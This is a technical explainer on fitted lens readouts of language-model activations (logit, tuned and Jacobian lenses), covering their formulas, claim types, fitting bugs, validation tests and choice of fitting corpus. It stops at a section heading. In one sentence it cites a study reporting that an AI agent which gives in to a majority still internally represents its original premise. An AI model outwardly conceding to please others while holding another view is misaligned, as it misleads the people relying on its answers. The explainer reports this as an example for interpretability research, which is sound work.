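# How to test whether a logit-lens-style readout fits well enough to support claims about a model

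## What a fitted lens is and what people claim from it

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers. A lens is a method for turning an activation into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Researchers use lenses to look for steps in a computation that never appear in the output, such as the planet a model has to identify before it can name the planet's colour.

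The simplest lens applies only the model's own output stage to the activation. A fitted lens first passes the activation through a map that researchers estimate from a sample of text. This map can make the readout much clearer, but any word in the readout may then be there because of how the estimation turned out rather than because of what the activation contains. The two main fitted lenses are the tuned lens, from 2023, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2026.

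### The residual stream and the logit lens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for its value after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $F_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds:

$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + F_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell,\le t})$$

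After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) fed vectors from the middle of GPT-2 straight into the model's output stage, a method called the logit lens. When GPT-2 was given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top-ranked continuation was "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. In general, the first layers gave nonsense, later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and good guesses appeared well before the final layer. Nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only some of what an activation holds.

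The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotation later and produce the same text, and the logit lens would return gibberish throughout. Nostalgebraist explained why it works on GPT-2 by suggesting that additive updates make it easy for layers to leave the coordinates alone, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies hold better in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports no interpretable logit-lens predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The logit lens was also consistently biased towards certain words. Its word probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B,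 averaged over a body of text, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from one series, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

Adding up all the updates shows what the logit lens leaves out:

$$h_{L,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

The logit lens treats the sum of the later layers' updates as zero. Belrose and colleagues identified two problems with this. First, the updates may have an average far from zero, which the model relies on as a constant offset. Second, the directions along which activations vary change between layers, and they differ more the further apart the layers are. A constant vector $b_\ell$ corrects the first problem and a matrix $A_\ell$ corrects the second, giving each layer an affine map $A_\ell h + b_\ell$.

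Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens reproduces the model's final word distribution as closely as possible. With $p_t$ for that final distribution and $q_{\ell,t}$ for the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, the quantity to minimise is the average KL divergence over the fitting corpus, the text from which the map is estimated:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_w p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{q_{\ell,t}(w)}\right]$$

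KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the lens gives low probability to words that have high probability under the model. The model's weights stay frozen. Each map starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens, and Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They trained the maps to match the model's prediction, whether or not it was correct. If they had used the true next word as the target, training would have pushed the maps to learn facts about language that the model lacks.

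### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) builds its map from derivatives, without training. A small vector $\delta$ added to the residual stream at source layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects later layers at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change at target layer $L$ and position $t'$ is approximately the Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ times $\delta$. The Jacobian is a matrix containing the derivative of each target coordinate with respect to each source coordinate.

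The Jacobian changes from text to text. To keep only what holds in general, Gurnee and colleagues average it over prompts, over source positions, and over current and later target positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The default fitting corpus is one thousand sequences of 128 tokens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that, for a residual stream with $d$ coordinates, each prompt requires one forward pass and $d$ backward passes. Reading an activation afterwards requires one matrix multiplication.

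In one notation the three readouts are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit lens:}\quad & \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_{\ell,t})\big)\\
\text{tuned lens:}\quad & \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell)\big)\\
\text{J-lens:}\quad & \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The logit lens is the tuned lens with $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, and it is the J-lens with $J_\ell = I$.

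The published formula for $J_\ell$ leaves some choices open, and people make them differently. Gurnee and colleagues' default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 targets the second-to-last layer. Their pseudocode sums over target positions and then averages over source positions, and Murphy and Brostow (2026) include that sum in the definition in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation cancels. Normalisation does not cancel the effect of other choices, such as which positions to include. The reference code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse a version that starts at the next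 position and so leaves out the effect on the current one.

The J-lens also gives each vocabulary word its own direction at each layer. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $w$, then $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$ is its J-lens vector, and the word's score before normalisation is the inner product of $v_w$ with the activation. The same vector can be used to edit the activation, because among all small additions of a given length, one along $v_w$ raises the score of $w$ the most, on average and to first order.

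### Predicting the output and measuring an effect

Although their formulas look alike, a tuned lens estimates the model's final output from an activation, while a J-lens estimates which outputs a small addition to that activation would make more likely, now or later, on average over many texts.

When the question is about the planet's colour, as in the earlier example, and an activation contains Mars, the final output tends to be "red". A map trained to predict the output therefore does well by turning Mars directly into "red", even if the model doesn't look up the colour until twenty layers later. Regression picks up whatever regularly goes along with the activation, including content that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative measures only what happens when an activation contains very slightly more Mars, too little to set off a lookup that was not already under way. Across ordinary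 text, most of which has nothing to do with the colours of planets, the main effect should be that the word "Mars" becomes more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues show this pattern on such a prompt. On a scale where the model's last layer is 100, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah". They chose their six side-by-side prompts to illustrate these failures, so the prompts don't show how common the failures are. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in DeepSeek V3, also describes the tuned lens as biased towards the eventual output.

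This argument is slightly too simple, though. The derivative runs through every later layer, so if a small increase in Mars reliably feeds into "red", then "red" gets some of the credit. Averaging over texts where that link is inactive reduces that credit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average derivative and the regression slope are even equal when activations follow a Gaussian distribution, although real activations are far from Gaussian. The tuned lens is also trained on the next token alone, while the J-lens counts effects on later positions as well. When the two lenses disagree about a prompt, the contrast between correlation and effect is therefore only one possible explanation.

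Which question is better depends on what the lens is used for. To find the depth at which a model settles on its answer, it is best to use a lens that predicts the answer well, which the J-lens does not. But a lens that predicts the answer well makes it harder to find the intermediate steps the model passes through on the way.

The J-lens has weak points of its own, and both lie between its definition and its use. A derivative describes small additions, but the readout multiplies $J_\ell$ by the entire activation, as if all of it were one small addition. The other weak point is the average. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They split the lens's response to a unit direction $v$ into three factors:

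$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the target layer, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both $\rho$ factors lie between 0 and 1. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally hard the opposite way in the other half, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens doesn't pick up the direction, even though it affects the output in every context. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model.

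### Four kinds of claim

People draw conclusions of very different reach from these word lists, and the evidence they need grows with the reach.

The most modest claim is about what one activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. They read the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly", where it gave "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven". They conclude that the model was representing the side task and its results, none of which showed in the copied text. *Silent Dissent* (2026) similarly claims that when an AI agent gives in to a majority, its activations at the start of its answer still represent the premise it started from. A fitted map can mislead here because it was fitted on other texts and may misdescribe this one. In the tuned lens, the constant $b_\ell$ can even supply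 the words by itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, it accounts for nearly all of the difference from the logit lens, whatever the input.

A layer claim describes how one checkpoint (one saved set of model weights) behaves from layer to layer. Much of the best-known lens work makes claims of this type. The results that Ostrow and colleagues list include that predictions sharpen gradually with depth, and that false examples in a prompt derail the answer only after a critical layer. *MicroLens* (2026) adds the claims that multilingual models pass through English and that models resolve multi-step questions internally. But each layer has its own map, so a word that first shows up at layer 40 may mark the depth at which the model computes it, or only the depth at which the map becomes accurate. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these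 explains the near-absence of content in the first third of their models.

The last layers also need care, because a lens can score well there just by reproducing the model's output. *Reading Between the Dots* reports a logit-lens score of 89.8% at layer 60 for the sum when DeepSeek V3 has to add two numerical facts. But the lens at layer 60 is the model's output, so the paper uses layer 59 as the best earlier layer.

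People also use lenses to make claims about how two checkpoints differ, usually a base model and a version with further training. Gurnee and colleagues report that after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the J-lens while the model is still processing the user's message. If the comparison uses one lens for both checkpoints, an apparent change in the model may only mean that the lens fits one of them better, and if each checkpoint has its own lens, the change may come from a difference between the two fits.

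How much this matters in practice is unclear and probably depends on the lens. Belrose and colleagues moved a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, the KL divergence rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and did not change significantly on conversations. This is reassuring about output agreement, but it does not show whether the moved lens still finds intermediate concepts. The public J-lens for Gemma came from the base model, so *Silent Dissent* fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned checkpoint as its main readout and kept the public one as a secondary readout.

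The widest claims cover a model family, which here means whatever set of checkpoints a claim is supposed to cover, so each claim needs to specify the set. It can be the sizes of one series, such as Pythia from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, or a base model with its fine-tuned descendants. It can also be the successive snapshots of a single training run, which the collection *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers for one model, or every model of one architecture, whoever trained it. Evidence about one of these sets provides little support for claims about the others. For example, ten snapshots of one run share training data and a random starting point, which ten models from ten companies do not.

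Murphy and Brostow make a family claim in a broad sense. They fitted J-lenses for 23 base language models from five series and asked whether the J-lens vectors for the same 1,456 words have the same pattern of angles in each model. On a similarity scale where unrelated patterns score 0 and matching ones score 1, pairs of models from different series averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, which means much of the late-layer agreement is present without a fitted map.

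An average over many models can hide those on which the lens fits badly. If fit quality also changes with model size, a trend in the fit will look like a trend in the models. Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly on large production models and say they do not know how their findings scale with model size. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* already reports a contrary result on a small model, GPT-2, where the J-lens did far worse than the plain logit lens. The scores alone do not show whether the cause is GPT-2 or that particular fit.

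## Checking that the fitted map is the one intended

A mistake in the code may explain a poor result, such as the J-lens's on GPT-2, or a good one, because a map computed at the wrong layer or averaged over the wrong positions can still return sensible words. Checking for such mistakes is quick. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the J-lens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, runs its checks in seconds on a Mac, while computing the maps for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes.

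### Fitting a tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues took their fitting text from the model's pretraining validation data where they could get it, joined the documents and cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens. At each training step, the code records the residual stream at every layer, and an optimiser adjusts each layer's affine map to reduce the KL divergence. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that fell linearly from 1.0 over the 250 steps.

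A tuned lens can be set to keep the model's last transformer layer between the affine map and the output stage. Belrose and colleagues left that layer out for GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and GPT-NeoX-20B, and tried both versions on BLOOM. They kept it for GPT-Neo, so part of that readout is the model's own nonlinear computation, and it is not quite the same kind of lens as the one for Pythia.

The training loss can help catch bugs, since it should start at the logit lens's value and fall. But it can also look normal when there is a bug. For example, if the code records the wrong layer, training will find a good map for that layer and the loss will fall as expected.

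### Fitting a J-lens

A J-lens has no loss at all, so a wrong fit and a right one look alike while the code runs. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published goes through these steps:

1. Run the model forward on one prompt and keep the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate $i$ of the target layer, set its gradient to 1 at every position, and run a backward pass. For each source layer and position $t$, this gives the total effect of $h_{\ell,t}$ on coordinate $i$ at position $t$ and all later positions.
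3. Average over source positions. The result is row $i$ of this prompt's matrix.
4. Repeat for all $d$ coordinates.
5. Average the finished matrices over prompts.

With $N$ prompts, and $V_p$ for the set of source positions that count in prompt $p$, this is

$$J_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{|V_p|}\sum_{t\in V_p}\;\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

One backward pass covers every source layer, because the gradient travels through all of them. With $N$ prompts and $d$ coordinates, the total is $N \times d$ passes, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts and a model with 4,096 coordinates, such as Olmo 3 7B. In practice, the code copies the prompt and handles many coordinates in one batch.

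The largest fit among the public lenses shows roughly how much compute fitting can take. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* covers a model of about 950 billion parameters with 6,144 coordinates. At 64 coordinates per batch, each prompt took 96 backward passes and about 526 seconds on eight H200 GPUs. The 250 prompts, divided between two such machines, took 18.6 hours. A much smaller fit, of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in *jspace-lenses*, took about nine minutes per prompt on an Apple laptop, which ran overnight to process 40 prompts.

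Fitting the map takes enough computation to encourage shortcuts, and each shortcut needs its own check. Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, lets people fit separate slices of the corpus in parallel and merge them. The merged map should equal the average of the partial maps, weighted by their prompt counts, and for Inkling it did to within $3.1\times10^{-5}$. The Qwen2.5-7B lens in another upload also called *jspace-lenses* uses a more drastic shortcut, replacing the 3,584 single-coordinate passes with 32 random combinations of coordinates. If the entries of a random vector $z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top J]=J$, so the estimate is right on average, but it has sampling noise that the exact calculation doesn't.

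### Four mistakes that showed no symptoms

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four errors made while writing the fitting code from scratch. Each wrong version produced plausible numbers and sensible-looking results for individual words. The errors became apparent only when the results didn't match a published lens closely enough.

The most instructive error was recording the vector entering a block instead of the vector leaving it. In the reference code, "layer $\ell$" means the output of block $\ell$. The input to block $\ell$ is the output of block $\ell-1$, so this error produces a correct map for layer $\ell-1$ but labels it layer $\ell$. The mislabelled map still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

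A cosine of 0.96 is too low to count as a match with a little noise. Two correct lenses for Olmo, fitted on separate samples of only 25 documents each, agreed at 0.9870, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.96. The cosine also starts high because the residual stream carries most vectors forward whatever the layers do. Even an untrained model with random weights scored 0.509 against the trained one. Subtracting this pass-through, by comparing $(J_\ell - I)^\top v$ instead of $J_\ell^\top v$ for a test direction $v$, lowered the untrained model's score to 0.008. Comparisons between lenses should use the subtracted version.

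Another error was to use the last layer as the target. This was wrong only because the aim was to match the published lens, which used the second-to-last layer (layer 30 in a 32-layer model, counting from 0). Gurnee and colleagues tried both targets and found that including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readout, possibly because that layer specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction.

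The code also included the final position of each prompt as a source. Nothing comes after it, so its sum over $t'$ has only one term, its effect on itself, which is close to the identity. Including it pulls the average slightly towards the logit lens. It is one of more than a hundred positions in a full 128-token prompt, which helps explain why the error was hard to see.

The remaining error was to pool all positions from all prompts into one average. The intended calculation averages within each prompt first, so every prompt counts equally. With pooling, a prompt with 120 usable positions has six times the weight of a prompt with 20. The two calculations agree if all prompts have the same length, so tests won't reveal the error until someone fits the map on a set that includes shorter documents.

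### Tests, and what a pass looks like

It makes sense to test the output stage first, by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the vector that the recording code stores for the last layer and comparing the scores with the model's own. The difference should be exactly zero, as it was for all four models in *JLence*. This test can catch a missing step in the readout. Gemma 2, for example, passes its scores through the function $30\tanh(x/30)$, and a readout without this step would rank the words correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. If the test uses the same recording code as the fit, it also shows whether that code has mistaken a block's input for its output, because the input to the last block does not reproduce the model's scores.

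The next check is to replace the fitted map with the identity matrix. The J-lens should then give exactly the same scores as the logit lens. *JLence* and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* both report a difference of 0.0. A tuned lens should pass the same test before its first training step, since it starts from the identity. Passing confirms that the readout applies the map properly, but the test cannot find a fault in the fitted map, because the identity has replaced it.

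The third test is to compute the map at the target layer itself. A small change there affects the target by exactly that change, and it doesn't affect other positions, so the result must be the identity. The Olmo code passed on both Olmo and Qwen, with diagonal values of 1.00000. The expected value depends on the averaging, however. *JLence* averages over all pairs of positions instead of summing over later ones. A prompt of $S$ positions has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs with $t'\ge t$, and only the $S$ pairs with $t'=t$ contribute an identity matrix, so the correct answer becomes

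$$\frac{S}{S(S+1)/2}\,I=\frac{2}{S+1}\,I$$

For 128 positions, the map at the target layer is about 0.016 times the identity. The constant doesn't change the readout, but someone who expected 1 on the diagonal would mistake it for a bug. The test also identifies the target layer, even if the configuration file lists a different one, because the map becomes a multiple of the identity there. The test can't detect mistakes in position handling, since any average of identity matrices is an identity matrix.

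Finite differences test the derivatives. Write $F$ for the rest of the model after the source layer. Add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of a direction $v$ to the activation, run the model, subtract the same amount, run it again, and compare:

$$Jv\;\approx\;\frac{F(h+\varepsilon v)-F(h-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The passing threshold depends on the numerical precision. The GPT-2 replication used 64-bit numbers and found a maximum relative error of $8.4\times10^{-7}$. *JLence* used 32-bit numbers and found errors of 0.5 to 2.1%. The test subtracts large, nearly equal numbers produced by two model runs, which loses most of the significant digits. The problem was worse in a bigger model, Gemma 2 9B, where the error was 33% at a step size of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 7% at 0.01 and 0.5% at 0.1. A failed test should therefore be rerun at several step sizes. If the error shrinks as $\varepsilon$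 grows, rounding is the likely cause and the derivative may well be correct.

Precision settings can also change without the user requesting it. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), which studies Jacobians but not lenses, reports results that are sensitive to small numerical errors. It uses 32-bit numbers, chooses the plain attention routine over the faster fused ones, and turns off TF32, a GPU mode that rounds 32-bit numbers to fewer bits during multiplication.

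Finite differences catch derivatives that are wrongly zero, a known risk with some batched derivative functions on Apple's GPUs. But they usually perturb the model at the same point where the code takes its derivatives, so if that point is at the wrong layer, the two results will agree and the check will miss the error. To check position handling as well, one can compute the full Jacobians for two short prompts of different lengths and average them by hand, following the written definition. The Olmo code's shortcut matched a brute-force Jacobian to within $5.4\times10^{-7}$, and gradients from earlier positions to later ones were exactly zero, as they should be.

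The last test is to reproduce someone else's lens, which exposed all four Olmo errors. After the corrections, the code matched the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine of 0.9984 and a vector length ratio of 0.9985. The comparison covered only 12 concept words, but a systematic mistake should affect most words. It also tested the code only on Qwen, because nobody had published a lens for Olmo 3. The identity test at the target layer also applies to Olmo itself. A stricter version of the reproduction test runs two programs on the same model. The port in *Silent Dissent* matched the reference code to $10^{-8}$ this way, which practically rules out a difference in method.

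### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Some models reuse their layers, which adds another way to record the wrong vector. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted J-lenses to Ouro-2.6B, which runs a stack of 48 layers four times for each prediction, and to Huginn-0125, which runs a core of four layers 16 times. An ordinary recorder has one slot per physical layer, so each pass overwrites the one before without an error message, and only the last pass remains. A lens fitted to Ouro from those recordings would cover only the fourth loop but appear to cover the whole model.

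Wang and Reid numbered each run of each layer separately, so layer 10 in the third loop of Ouro becomes layer $48\times2+10=106$. They attached a separate recorder to each run. Their tests check that every run of a layer yields different activations and that the last recorded state reproduces the model's scores exactly.

They ran into three more problems that raise no error. With the wrong argument, Huginn runs all its repetitions in a mode that doesn't track gradients, so every derivative through them is exactly zero. Huginn also starts from a random state, so without a fixed seed the lens averages over different computations. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by repeating parts of the forward pass, which triggers the recorders again and makes their count wrong.

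### Different lenses under one name

A lens can pass every test and still differ from another correct lens, because people choose different settings. The table compares four lenses, which come, in order, from Gurnee and colleagues, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, and Wang and Reid.

| Model | Target layer | Opening positions skipped | Fitting corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
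| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | second-to-last | none in the pseudocode | 1,000 sequences resembling pretraining data |
| Olmo 3 7B | second-to-last | 4 | 25 documents from the Pile |
| Qwen3-8B | last | 16 | 1,000 prompts from FineWeb |
| Ouro-2.6B | last layer of each loop | 16 | 1,000 prompts from WikiText-103 |

Other releases vary even more. *prabodha-lenses* contains several lenses fitted on 16 prompts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a lens fitted on 24 chain-of-thought texts. A collection called *jacobian lens* includes lenses with alternative target layers, which the fitting code accepts as an argument. The method of averaging also varies. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a later variant, the J++-lens, which sorts activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight results with fitted weights.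 It still has one matrix per layer, so its file would look like any other J-lens file.

Gurnee and colleagues tried five J-lens recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a mean and a median, and found fairly consistent results, with a small advantage for the mean and the second-to-last layer. But this may not hold for other models. On GPT-2, skipping the first 32 positions instead of none improved the J-lens's typical rank for the right word at early layers about twentyfold. Two J-lenses therefore need to be compared on the model in question before they are treated as interchangeable.

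The lens may also have been fitted on a different checkpoint from the one it is used to read. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to read later versions as well. The false-facts paper likewise reads all its models with a lens fitted on the original model. Both papers disclose this, but a user who downloads a lens file labeled only with a model name can't tell which version it was fitted on.

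### The record to publish with a lens

The card for a widely used collection, also called *jacobian lens* and browsable on the website Neuronpedia, names the fitting library but none of the settings. Someone who wants to repeat or compare a fit needs at least the following:

- The model revision, as a commit hash, because the files behind a model name can change. solarkyle, in *jspace lenses*, gives one for each of five models.
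- The corpus manifest, meaning the dataset, the exact documents and their order, the prompt count and the length at which the code cuts them off. For Qwen3-8B, the card gives the starting offset of each of the four slices.
- The seed for anything random, including document sampling and, in a model like Huginn, the starting state. The Olmo lenses use 32 random test directions from one fixed seed at every checkpoint, so a change between checkpoints cannot come from the directions.
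- The positions used, with the number skipped at the start, the treatment of the final position, and the order of averaging.
- The target layer, with a note on whether numbering starts at 0 and whether "layer" means a block's input or its output.
- The numerical precision of the weights, the calculation and the running average, which can all differ. The Inkling fit used 4-bit weights, 16-bit calculation and a 32-bit average.

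The record should also include test results, and these must come from the file that people will download. The Qwen3-8B card reports a sanity check and agreement scores by layer, but both come from a 100-prompt pilot, while the download is the 1,000-prompt lens. The uploader says so and suggests rerunning them. The Inkling release includes two half-lenses, each fitted on a different set of 125 prompts, so anyone can measure how much the map depends on the sample without fitting another lens.

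## Choosing the text the lens is fitted on

Two lenses fitted with the same correct code, such as the two Inkling half-lenses, can still differ because they were fitted on different prompts. Choosing a fitting corpus means deciding how much text to use, what kind of text to use, and which token positions count towards the map. People often change two of these at once and then can't tell which one mattered.

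### How much text

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues fitted J-lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They compared the lenses on a recovery score, which measures how highly a lens ranks known intermediate concepts. They also measured how much the model's output changed when they removed a concept's J-lens direction from the activations. With about 10 sequences, the J-lens already beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more text improved it modestly.

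Ten sequences of 128 tokens contain only 1,280 tokens, or about two pages of text, but each sequence has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a current or later target position, and every pair contributes a derivative. A small error in the map will also rarely push a concept far down the ranking, so it usually has little effect on the score. Using fewer prompts saves considerable time on large models. At the speed of the Inkling fit, 10 prompts would take about an hour and a half on one eight-GPU machine, and 1,000 would take six days.

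This result comes from one model and six task sets built by the same researchers. The score also counts a concept as found if it ranks highly at any layer, so a lens that works badly at half its layers can still score well. Ten prompts may therefore be enough to find a concept at some layer, but too few to support a claim about a particular layer.

Outliers also distort small samples more. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobians of individual prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. If one prompt's Jacobian has ten times the norm of each of the others, it supplies 29% of the total norm (10/34) in a fit on 25 prompts, but only 1% in a fit on 1,000. The plain mean still did slightly better than the median on Sonnet 4.5, but that is unsurprising with 1,000 prompts and is weak evidence about a fit on 25.

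### What kind of text

Gurnee and colleagues tried fitting the lens on narrower text distributions than their pretraining-like default and found no meaningful improvement. They don't name these distributions, and some may have made the lens worse, which would also count as no improvement.

A more detailed comparison exists for Pythia-2.8B, although its purpose was different. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, needed a standard transformer to compare with other kinds of model. They had an old J-lens for Pythia, fitted on 16 prompts from the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books, papers and code that is also Pythia's training data. They then fitted a new one on 1,000 prompts from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and kept the old lens to see how much the scores depended on the fit. These are the recovery scores over all source layers:

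| Task | WikiText, 1,000 prompts | Pile, 16 prompts | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.296 |
| Multilingual | 0.324 | 0.333 | 0.214 |
| Order of operations | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.583 |
| Poetry | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| Association | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Typo correction | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.287 |

The two J-lenses differ by at most 0.016, and both beat the logit lens on all six tasks. The J-lens fitted on about sixty times less text is slightly ahead of the other on five of them.

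Whether a difference of 0.016 is small depends on the task. On multi-step questions, the J-lens leads the logit lens by about 0.17, so the choice between the two J-lenses hardly matters. On poetry, the new lens leads the logit lens by only 0.045, and the two J-lenses differ by 0.015, a third of that. With 98 poetry prompts, one or two going from the worst possible score to the best would produce a difference of that size.

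The comparison can't rule out an effect of corpus size or of the kind of text, because both changed together, as Wang and Reid point out. Nobody recorded the model revision for the old fit, so it may have changed too. Suppose that more text raises the poetry score by 0.030, but that Wikipedia, which contains little verse, lowers it by 0.045. These two larger effects would together produce the observed drop of 0.015.

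Separating the two effects takes four fits, two of which are missing. With the multi-step scores filled in, the design is:

| | 16 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | $P_{16}=0.474$ | $P_{1000}$, missing |
| WikiText | $W_{16}$, missing | $W_{1000}=0.470$ |

The average effect of more text, and the average effect of switching from the Pile to WikiText, are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{size} &= \tfrac12\big[(P_{1000}-P_{16})+(W_{1000}-W_{16})\big]\\
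\text{corpus} &= \tfrac12\big[(W_{16}-P_{16})+(W_{1000}-P_{1000})\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The difference that Wang and Reid could measure, $W_{1000}-P_{16}$, is the sum of the two. The complete design also shows whether extra text helps more on one corpus than on the other. It probably helps more on the Pile, since 16 prompts from a mixed collection can differ a lot from the next 16. This variation is also why the 16-prompt fits need repeating on several samples. Five samples from each corpus come to 160 prompts, far fewer than the 1,000 needed for the missing fit. All the fits should use the same model revision and the same positions.

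People sometimes fit a lens on the kind of text they want to read with it. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fits its lens on 24 chain-of-thought texts. The paper's main measurement is how many of the lens's top ten words come from a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms, such as "false" and "mistaken". Written reasoning often contains self-correction, so a lens fitted on it might favour such words more than a lens fitted on encyclopedia articles would. The paper uses one lens for all its models, so a constant preference would largely cancel when it compares them, but not in the raw counts. Comparing this lens with a second one, fitted on 24 texts of another kind, would show how large the preference is.

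Code, dialogue and languages other than English need a similar test. The multilingual row in the Pythia table is weak evidence, because its prompts are in several languages but neither fitting corpus was chosen for its languages. A better test would fit one lens on each kind of text, with equal numbers of prompts, and score every lens on every kind. If a lens fitted on English prose does as well on Python as a lens fitted on Python, the English lens can be used for both.

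### Which positions count

Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first several tokens of each sequence, where the model has little context, and positions where the next token is something like punctuation. Neither change meaningfully improved the Sonnet 4.5 lens, but on GPT-2, skipping the first tokens made a large difference at early layers. The test is therefore worth repeating on each model, even if it showed no effect on another.

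For the Pythia lens and their other main fits, Wang and Reid exclude the first 16 positions and the last one, using 111 of 128. The model still processes the excluded tokens, so the others keep their full context. The rule applies to both source and target positions. Since a position can't affect earlier ones, applying the rule to targets as well only removes the last target position.

The remaining positions are weighted unequally because the sum runs over current and later positions. The first usable position contributes 111 derivatives and the last contributes one, so the first quarter of the usable positions accounts for about 44% of all pairs. Effects on distant tokens are probably weaker than effects on nearby ones, which would reduce the imbalance in the finished map. Still, changing the number of skipped positions can affect the map more than one would expect from the number alone.

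The cut-off length matters for the same reason. Sequences of 128 tokens contain no position beyond the 128th and no effect that reaches further than about a hundred tokens. Using a lens fitted on them to read token 5,000 of a conversation assumes that activations there behave similarly. Fitting a second lens on a few longer sequences and comparing the two maps would test this assumption.

### Split-sample agreement

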